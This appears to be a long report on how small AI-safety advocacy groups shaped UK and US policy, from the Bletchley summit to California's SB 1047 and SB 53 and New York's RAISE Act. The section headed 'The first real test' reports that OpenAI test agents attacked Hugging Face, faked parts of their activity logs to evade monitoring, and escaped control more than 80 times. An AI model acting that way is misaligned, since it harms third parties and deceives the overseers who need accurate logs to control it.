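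In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from powerful technologies, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. The letter also called for new regulators, certification and liability rules. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety instead published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak freely, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

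No government ordered a pause. The one-sentence statement was easier to sign because it demanded nothing specific. But that also left governments free to act on it in almost any way they liked, and a company head could sign it and still oppose a particular law. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, Sam Altman of OpenAI went from telling Congress that regulation was essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision within 15 months. The institute, which focuses on corporate power, also argues that concern about extinction often drew attention away from harms companies were already causing.

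### How Britain came to host the summit

Britain was the government that responded most visibly to these warnings, and enough documents are public to trace how it happened.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | A House of Lords committee proposes a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI |
| March 2023 | The government publishes a white paper that calls it premature to regulate the models behind systems like ChatGPT; the pause letter appears in the same month |
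| Spring 2023 | The government sets up a taskforce on AI models with £100 million |
| 24 May 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

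Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman wrote the fullest history of these events, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), at the Centre for the Governance of AI, itself a small organization in this field. They describe concern spreading into Parliament after the pause letter. For example, the Conservative MP Damian Collins referred to the letter in a Commons debate and argued that companies should have to show their systems are safe.

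The extinction statement came too late to explain why Sunak was interested. The Center for AI Safety published it six days after he met the three company heads on 24 May, and their joint statement with the UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), already listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. However, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting who said Sunak surprised the visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak may have seen the text before its release, in which case a small group had influenced the prime minister's questions in private. The two people, speaking more than a year later, may also have merged separate conversations.

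It is also unclear who proposed the summit. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the company heads argued that month that Britain could lead one. In TIME's account, Sunak invited them to a summit the government was already planning. The Lords committee had suggested something similar five years earlier, so the general idea could have arisen without a campaign group.

The statement's effect is easier to see in how Sunak presented the summit. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentioned the previous week's warning from "dozens of leading experts" near the top, but it also cited talks among the G7 countries and the meeting with the company heads. A few days later, Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us". The Center for AI Safety had put the pioneers' names on one page, and a prime minister can repeat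 a warning from pioneers much more comfortably than one from a campaign group.

The choice of people also mattered. The taskforce originally aimed to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage the use of reliable models. In June the government shifted the taskforce's focus towards safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge. Hogarth, a technology investor, had signed the pause letter and publicly warned against the race to build AI. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he called the field of AI safety under-resourced.

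Matt Clifford, another investor, had helped design the taskforce that spring, knew the heads of the leading companies personally and led negotiations at the summit, according to TIME. Political scientists call such people policy entrepreneurs, because they put their own time, contacts and reputation behind an idea and push it when officials are ready to act. Clifford and Hogarth shared enough of the small advocacy groups' concerns to act on them from inside government, though neither was on the staff of one.

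Clifford gave a different explanation for the summit when MPs asked about it a week later. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he says that existing models had surprised their creators and that companies would spend 10 to 100 times as much on the next ones. By that account, Sunak was responding to the technology, but he also had political reasons. Ritchie and colleagues describe him as having extensive Silicon Valley connections and looking for economic growth and a global role for Britain outside the European Union. The summit announcement also advertised new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic.

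Sunak would probably have done something international on AI in 2023 without either letter. ChatGPT had made the subject unavoidable, and a British prime minister can call a summit and fund a taskforce without a new law. The small groups more likely influenced what the summit covered. Without them, it might have been closer to what the Lords committee had in mind, with less about the most extreme risks and more about bias and data protection. This is real influence over an agenda, but it depended on a leader who wanted to use what the groups offered. Government support also seemed to matter most on the 98 Washington issues.

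Clifford says the summit produced more than its organizers had expected that summer. All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, and companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Clifford was judging his own work, but the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* also points to concrete results that nobody could have counted on beforehand. The AI Safety Institute outlasted Sunak's government and had tested 16 models by January 2025, with about ten times the budget of its American counterpart.

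The institute still depended on the companies' cooperation. When officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, the companies would not consider it, and the government withdrew the request. According to TIME, the institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. Sunak also declined to "rush to regulate", so the warnings led to a new public body but no binding rules on developers.

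Some critics think such campaigns backfire. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that activists who fear AI have only accelerated its development. The British case gives this limited support, since the same announcement warned about AI and promoted Britain as a place to build it. But the government was courting AI companies before the letters appeared, so the campaigners can't have caused much of that promotion.

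### Think tanks in Washington

In the United States, experts often reach officials through think tanks, and congressional staffers are more inclined to use those that share their politics. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, describes an example at RAND, a large research organization. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. That month, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott drafted a proposal to license advanced AI systems and wrote that it had gone to about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND says the funding did not influence its recommendations.

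Alstott later testified to a Senate panel, where the Republican senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". By his description, Romney was already afraid, which fits the evidence that information mostly strengthens existing leanings. Congress did not adopt licensing.

RAND may have had more success with the executive branch. Its head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. President Biden's executive order followed at the end of that month and required developers of the most powerful systems to report their training runs and safety tests. Matheny had overseen technology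 policy at the White House before joining RAND, which makes his claim plausible, but he was describing his own organization's influence. A ten-person group with no former officials on its staff is unlikely to get the same reception.

### Fellows in government offices

A fellowship goes further by placing an expert inside a legislator's office or a government department. An outside organization recruits the expert and pays their salary, an arrangement US law has allowed since 1970. The host office decides what the fellow works on, so the organization has to rely on the fellow to be useful and on the office to listen.

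Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped create. Fellows worked for three senators leading on AI legislation, for congressional committees and in the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments. Another fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI, while the senator was promoting a licensing plan.

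The critics in Politico's report made several objections. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies and fellows might help write laws affecting those companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from.

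Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows. It also said that its OpenAI grant was not an investment, and that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Several offices said senior staff supervised their fellows, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

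Some of the criticism was overstated. Stretton described the AI industry as inserting its staffers into Congress, but a foundation was funding the placements, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing. Lazzaro (2023) called the network's influence covert, although Horizon listed many of the placements on its website. Long-term risk also did not crowd out every other concern, since Congress passed a law in 2025 against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

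The objection about selection is harder to dismiss. In a 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even without testing anyone's beliefs, a programme can draw like-minded applicants because of who hears about it and wants to apply. But the Washington Examiner notes that some fellows published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

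The fellows' effect is unknown. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and many received permanent jobs afterwards. One supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, who had also hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Export controls on chips already had support from both parties, so some of this work would have gone ahead anyway. A fair test would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one.

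Fellows are probably more useful for improving an office's work than for changing its goals. They can spend months on a definition that a visiting advocate would get half an hour to explain. But a senator who opposes a rule has no reason to let a fellow draft it.

The funding also gives opponents something to attack. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had criticized Open Philanthropy. The foundation answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits. A group that pays for fellows can't prevent such attacks, but it can publish its funders and every placement from the start, which would meet Skaggs's objection at almost no cost.

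## Writing bills for lawmakers who already agree

A small advocacy group can draft a bill, an amendment or a speech for a legislator who already wants one. This is similar to the help a fellow gives from inside the legislator's office.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that most lobbying is help of this kind. Legislators have to work to influence a policy, by writing proposals, negotiating and recruiting colleagues, and they never have enough time or staff for all the issues they care about. A lobbyist specializes in one or two issues, and so can supply research, draft text or a list of wavering colleagues with far less work than the legislator's office would need. The help lets legislators get more done toward their goals without changing those goals.

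Suppose a legislator's office works 100 hours a week and always spends a fifth of its effort on AI. A group saves the office ten hours by writing a speech the legislator had already decided to give. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours and spends 22 of them on AI, so the group has added only two hours of work on its issue. The other eight go to the legislator's other priorities. If the office spent 60 percent of its effort on AI, the group would have added six hours. So a group should help its strongest allies most.

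Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant, in which the office gets help only if it also puts in time. If the group works an hour on an amendment for every hour the office does, the first office's 20 hours on AI produce 40 hours of work. Helping an aide draft an amendment should therefore achieve more than sending a finished report.

If the theory is right, groups will rarely lobby opponents or undecided legislators. Their lobbying will affect how hard allies work, what they draft and which issues they raise, but it will hardly change votes, since the allies would have voted the same way anyway. Groups with no money or members will still get meetings, because friendly legislators need the groups' knowledge.

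The theory has mixed implications for which offices to help. Ten hours of outside work adds a tenth to the capacity of an office with 100 hours of staff time, but only a fortieth to that of an office with 400, so outside expertise should matter most in offices with few staff. However, Hall and Deardorff also predict that groups will favour the most productive allies, such as committee chairs, who have more staff and control the agenda.

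They do expect groups to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, but they think these conditions seldom occur together. They also see a problem for democracy, because groups that can afford more lobbyists can give their allies more help. Representation can then be "compromised without individual representatives being compromised".

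### Evidence from bills that groups write

California is a good place to test the theory because its legislative staff often record when an outside organization "sponsors" a bill. Such a sponsor writes the text and finds a legislator to introduce it. According to *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), 40 percent of the bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 had an outside sponsor, as did more than 60 percent of those that became law. Sponsored bills were therefore more than twice as likely to pass as unsponsored ones. The link remained when the study compared bills that were similar in other ways, but groups may still have picked bills that were likely to pass for reasons the data didn't capture.

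Legislators relied less on these bills as they gained experience, which fits the idea that groups supply knowledge the office lacks. Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* reports that 27 percent of the roughly 4,800 bills introduced in 2011–12 listed a sponsoring interest group, most often a labour union or a liberal public interest group rather than a business. KQED, a public broadcaster, found that all but four of California's 120 legislators carried at least one sponsored bill in 2013–14. Both counts are probably too low, because some lawmakers don't like to admit that someone else wrote their bill.

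The experiments on lobbying mostly fit the theory too, since information worked best on people who already leaned the right way. The theory may also explain some of the failures, because random assignment sent lobbyists to many legislators they would normally have skipped, and Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbying those legislators achieves nothing.

Hall and Deardorff reject Austen-Smith and Wright's view that groups lobby friendly lawmakers to counter lobbying by the other side. If that were the reason, groups would concentrate on allies who might change sides, but the strongest allies get the most attention. The older view of trade policy is that groups buy favourable decisions with money, but Serlin and You (2026) write that this conflicts with much of the evidence on how lobbying works.

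Contrary to the prediction about staff, better-staffed legislatures responded more to information about AI in Schiff and Schiff's email experiment. An office may need some spare capacity before it can use outside help, just as a recipient needs some money of its own to use a matching grant.

None of this evidence shows how much a sponsor's work changes the final law, because nobody has randomly assigned drafting help to legislators. The AI bills in California and New York don't show this either, but enough documents exist to compare what groups asked for with what became law.

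### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, which a high-school student founded; and Economic Security California Action, which mostly works on economic policy.

According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, the bill would have required companies to determine whether their most powerful models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to be able to shut them down, and to hire outside auditors every year. Companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including one that hurt nobody but clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. An early version also created a state body to oversee these models, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy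 and Consumer Protection wanted that body to be able to update the law's definition of covered models.

Technology companies and investors campaigned against the bill, and Wiener accepted major cuts in August 2024. The cuts removed the new oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue a company for careless safety practices before harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and afterwards judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the risks it addressed "hypothetical".

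The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the CCIA, a trade association that lobbies for technology companies, summarizes his view as being that the bill was "too broadly written and not appropriately risk based".

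The sponsors of SB 1047 had found a committed author and a majority in both houses, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. But he responded to it by setting up a group of experts to advise on what California should do instead.

### The expert report

Newsom chose the experts, so the sponsors had little control over what came next. One of the three leaders of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Advocates could still comment, and the draft's reviewers included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who had supported SB 1047.

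The report recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. This differed greatly from SB 1047, which would have let the state sue a company for a catastrophe caused by its carelessness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar shift from liability to transparency in several states, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

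The report gave Wiener a second chance. In early 2025 he had introduced SB 53, a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre for AI research. On 9 July he added safety rules for the largest developers, and his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented them as drawing on the governor's experts. Newsom would find it awkward to veto a bill based on recommendations he had commissioned.

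### SB 53

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, another small safety group, became the third sponsor. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, was by then at Encode, so some of the expertise carried over. The public record doesn't show who wrote which clause. The sponsors probably supplied much of the technical drafting and helped organize supporters, but the basic design came from the expert report.

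The bill's supporters included unions, civil-society groups and Anthropic. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others said they would oppose it unless the legislature changed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists 13 ways the legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The legislature removed the independent audits, excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine by 90 percent. Large developers would now have to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing them.

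The votes show almost none of this. The Senate had passed an early version 37 to 0, and the Assembly committee had approved the bill 10 to 0 before these cuts. Both sides fought over the text, as the subsidy theory predicts. But companies can also help their allies with drafting, and they got more of the late changes than the sponsors did. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The committee's list doesn't show which opponent asked for which change, and the governor's office probably wanted some of them too.

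Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Whistleblower protection survived in a weaker form. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, which is why Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) calls it an illusion.

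### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Bores had worked in the technology industry and probably needed less technical help than most legislators. Encode and other safety groups supported the bill. New York's bill documents don't list outside sponsors the way California's do, so it's harder to know what these groups contributed to the text.

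The first version required yearly outside audits, but the authors dropped that requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June. The version that passed was still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill before signing it in December 2025. The changes removed the ban and brought most of the rest close to California's law. The final law kept the legislature's reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's, and created a dedicated state office to oversee the companies.

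| Provision | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, signed | RAISE, passed June 2025 | RAISE, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies face the strictest rules | Over $100 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing to train models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
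| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both governors signed only after their state's bill had lost most of the provisions that would have cost companies money or delayed a release. The remaining provisions were mostly disclosure requirements. Wiener's office said that SB 53 would write into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. That made the law easier to pass, but companies might have done much of what it requires anyway.

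### The first real test

SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". Before the final vote, the legislature narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if someone dies or is injured. A cyberattack by a model acting without human supervision counts only if it contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

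Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. One category in SB 53 does cover models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But that category excludes tests designed to produce such behaviour, and it applies only if the deception clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. An official from the state's emergency services office told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered it. That seems likely, because SB 1047 counted incidents that raised the risk of catastrophe, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for.

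The RAISE Act's definition is similar. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the public records law doesn't apply to the reports. New York would probably have learned nothing from the company about the attack either, though the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

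Enforcement has been slow to start. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

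When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also accuses the company of withholding information from investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). If the allegations are true, a rule requiring reports of loss of control even when no one is injured might have alerted the state to many of these cases months earlier.

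New York has been hiring people to apply the RAISE Act. The state's new AI office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration website in November. That month the state's attorney general also created a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

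A group can keep working for its allies after a law passes. Hall and Miler (2008) apply the subsidy theory to legislators who challenge government agencies. These challenges take a lot of time and usually earn legislators little credit, and Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists do part of the work. A group that knows SB 53's definitions could do the same for Bauer-Kahan's committee by comparing each company's published plan with what the company did.

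By December 2026, leaders in both states were discussing stronger AI laws. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53. Hochul raised the idea of requiring a kill switch. Bonta and a state senator proposed a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The federal government had repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, but none of these attempts had removed SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

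### How much the groups changed

The laws would not have passed without conditions that the groups didn't create. One was having allies in government, who also mattered on the 98 Washington issues. Wiener and Bores were committed to the issue, and Wiener had published his first outline months before the sponsors' names appeared on a bill. Democrats held the governor's office and both houses of the legislature in both states, so neither bill faced a divided government. ChatGPT had already made AI a public worry, and the biggest companies had promised to do much of what the laws would require.

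The sponsors probably had the most influence in 2024. Without them, Wiener might have introduced a vaguer bill or waited, and without SB 1047 and its veto, there might have been no expert report. By mid-2025, Newsom's experts had recommended transparency rules and Wiener had a bill ready, so some version of SB 53 was likely to pass with or without any one group.

A rough calculation shows what this could be worth. Suppose the sponsors raised the chance of a serious bill in 2024 from 50 to 90 percent. Suppose also that such a bill raised the chance of a California safety law by the end of 2025 from 10 to 60 percent. Then the chance of a law was 55 percent with the sponsors and 35 percent without them:

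0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

These inputs are guesses. If the sponsors had half as much effect on the bill's chances, the result would fall from 20 percentage points to 10. Even that would be a large effect for a few small organizations, and far more than ControlAI's amendment achieved in Britain. The sponsors also deserve some credit for effects outside California. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which passed its own law in 2026. KPMG (2026) suggests that such laws could become a de facto national standard.

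The groups had more influence on whether California passed a law than on what was in it. The sponsors wanted audits and broader reporting, and lost both. So far the main practical result is that companies publish safety plans, some of which they were already publishing.

State legislatures still look like a better starting point than Congress for a small group. They pass AI laws that Congress does not, and a California law reaches most of the leading American developers because they are based there. Unions and trade associations sponsor bills in California every year, and a small non-profit can do the same. But the three states that passed these laws have some of the country's larger and better-staffed legislatures, which suggests that drafting help is most useful to an ally who already has the staff and votes to use it. A part-time legislature may need the help more but still be unable to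 pass the bill.

The wording of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 deserved as much effort from a group working on incident reporting as the campaign to get a law. The legislature narrowed the definition late, when sponsors had little time and a signature was close. Before that stage, a group could decide which clause it would give up last and ask the bill's author to agree. The author can refuse, because a legislator who shares the group's aim may still prefer a weak law to another veto.

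## When groups join coalitions

The three organizations that sponsored SB 53 together were a coalition, meaning a group of organizations that openly coordinate toward a shared policy goal. Newmark and Nownes surveyed more than 2,000 lobbyists across all 50 states for *Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (2025) and found that coalitions tend to be small, with ten members or fewer.

### What a small group gains and gives up

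Suppose the group working on incident reporting recruits a nurses' union, a consumer organization and an association of community banks. The union has members in nearly every district, so legislators who ignored the group will now hear from voters. The banks' lobbyist knows people in the party that the group finds hardest to reach. One partner can draft amendments while another finds witnesses for a hearing. A legislator who sees a union and a banking association asking for the same rule can also guess that supporting it won't cause much trouble at home.

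Each partner will want something in return. The nurses want the rule to cover hospital software, the banks want the reports to stay confidential, and the consumer organization wants the public to see them. The four may end up asking for "meaningful incident reporting", a phrase they can all sign but that leaves someone else to define "serious". Coordination also takes time, and the work grows faster than the membership, because five partners make 10 pairs that can disagree and 20 partners make 190. Sharing credit is a problem for a group that depends on grants, because several applicants may each tell a foundation that they won the same law. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, adds that unlikely partners can damage a group's reputation. For example, a safety group that campaigns beside an AI company may lose supporters who distrust the company.

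### Why variety matters more than headcount

Early studies, by Haider-Markel and by Mahoney and Baumgartner, found that working in a coalition was unrelated to success or associated with less of it. Later research examined which coalitions succeed. Nelson and Yackee (2012) studied rules written by US federal agencies and found that coalitions had influence when they showed consensus and included members who could supply technical information. Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that the White House reviewed before publication and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Agreement among small non-profits may therefore have less influence than agreement among companies.

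The largest study of Congress is by the political scientist Geoff Lorenz, who summarizes it in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Lorenz used records of which organizations had publicly supported or opposed more than 4,700 bills between 2005 and 2014 to study which bills committees took up for markup, the session in which members amend a bill and decide whether to send it on. Bills whose supporters came from many industries and causes were substantially more likely to get a markup. Large coalitions did worse than smaller ones, other things being equal, and supporters' campaign contributions made no detectable difference.

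Variety and headcount are easy to confuse, so researchers measure them separately. One common score is:

diversity = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The score is 1 − Σs², where each s is the share of members that comes from one sector. Twenty AI safety groups score 0 because they all come from the same sector. Just five groups score 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8 if they are a union, a church, a trade association, a consumer organization and a veterans' group.

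Lorenz's explanation is that chairs have little committee time and don't want to waste it on bills that will die later. A second letter from an AI safety group adds little to what the chair learned from the first, while a letter from a church adds information about different voters and legislators. A coalition of such different groups is also hard to hold together, so its existence suggests that the members care about the bill.

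The records behind these results cover a minority of bills and lean towards prominent ones. They also count every organization that took the same position, even if some never spoke to each other, so they describe sides more than coalitions. Markup is an early stage, and many bills that reach it never become law.

Small groups have allied with unlikely partners to make up for a lack of money. Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) makes this argument about advocates for low-income Americans, drawing on the years before the 1996 welfare reform. One proposal at the time, a "family cap", would have denied extra payments to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Feminist groups opposed it as punitive, and anti-abortion groups opposed it because they feared it would lead to more abortions. The final law left the choice to the states. This example helps explain how such alliances work, but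 a single law can't establish how much they usually add.

Studies disagree about when diversity helps a coalition. Junk examined 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. More diverse coalitions had more success getting the policy they wanted on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less success on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that politicians fear a backlash when a contested decision has narrow support, and that partners cooperate better under outside pressure. On a quiet issue, politicians don't need the reassurance of broad support, and the coalition still has to work to keep unlike members together.

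*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) found nearly the opposite in US agencies. Dwidar collected comments signed jointly by several organizations on almost 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organization, especially on less prominent rules. Coalitions with members from both political camps did no better, nor did those dominated by business. The difference may be due to the setting, since officials drafting an obscure rule don't face re-election and may have few other sources of advice. Comments that combine several kinds of expertise may therefore be more useful to them than evidence of support from both political camps.

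For incident reporting, the two studies support different approaches at different stages. An AI bill in 2026 attracts many lobbyists, and Junk found that varied coalitions help in those conditions. Almost nobody will take an interest in the regulator's form for reporting incidents, but in Washington a joint comment on it from engineers, hospital staff and consumer advocates could still help. A group that wants a European parliament to adopt a technical amendment no one else has noticed should probably ask for it alone.

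A varied membership isn't enough by itself. Dwidar later followed more than 20,000 organizations and 1,700 coalitions working for social, racial and economic justice. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, Dwidar concludes that the only coalitions that succeed systematically are those that combine different backgrounds and specialties and are set up so that members learn from one another and adapt.

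### When groups join likely winners

None of these researchers assigned coalitions to bills at random, and groups may prefer to join bills that already look likely to succeed. Suppose that 20 of 100 bills have a 50 percent chance of a markup and the other 80 have a 5 percent chance. Suppose also that organizations from many sectors join 60 percent of the promising bills and 10 percent of the weak ones, and that their support changes nothing. Diverse coalitions then back 12 promising bills and eight weak ones:

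(12 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.05) ÷ 20 = 32 percent get a markup

(8 × 0.5 + 72 × 0.05) ÷ 80 = 9.5 percent of the other bills get one

Bills with diverse support could do more than three times as well even if the coalitions had no effect, because groups may favor bills that are already likely to pass. Something like this does seem to happen. Heaney and Leifeld (2018), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may put more into a coalition that includes both parties if they see this as a sign that it will win.

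Lorenz's result on size is a reason to doubt that organizations' tendency to join likely winners fully explains the effect of variety. If it did, the bills most likely to succeed should attract the most supporters, and large coalitions should do well, but they did worse. This isn't conclusive, because large coalitions might form around bills that face fierce opposition, which would hide an effect of joining winners. Variety probably has some effect of its own, but probably a smaller one than measured.

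Diverse coalitions may also be getting rarer in the United States. In a podcast interview (Grossmann 2025, *Counterproductive interest group polarization*), the political scientist Jesse Crosson describes groups taking positions outside their expertise to keep their party's allies united. If most groups now line up by party, a coalition that crosses party lines should be a stronger signal to a committee chair than it used to be, but it will be harder to build.

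### The vote of 99 to 1

The clearest AI case began in May 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban included no federal rules to replace the state ones. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also backed it. The House passed the bill with the ban included.

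The moratorium's opponents were on the same side but weren't really a coalition, since many of them never coordinated. They ranged from the Teamsters union and the civil rights organization NAACP to the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The best account of the last weeks is Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025), for the Associated Press.

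| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | About 40 state attorneys general from both parties | Wrote to Congress against the ban |
| 5 June | Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee | Tied the ban to $500 million in broadband grants |
| Late June | A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas | Wrote to Congress against the ban |
| Late June | Parents whose children had died after online harms | Asked senators to remove it |
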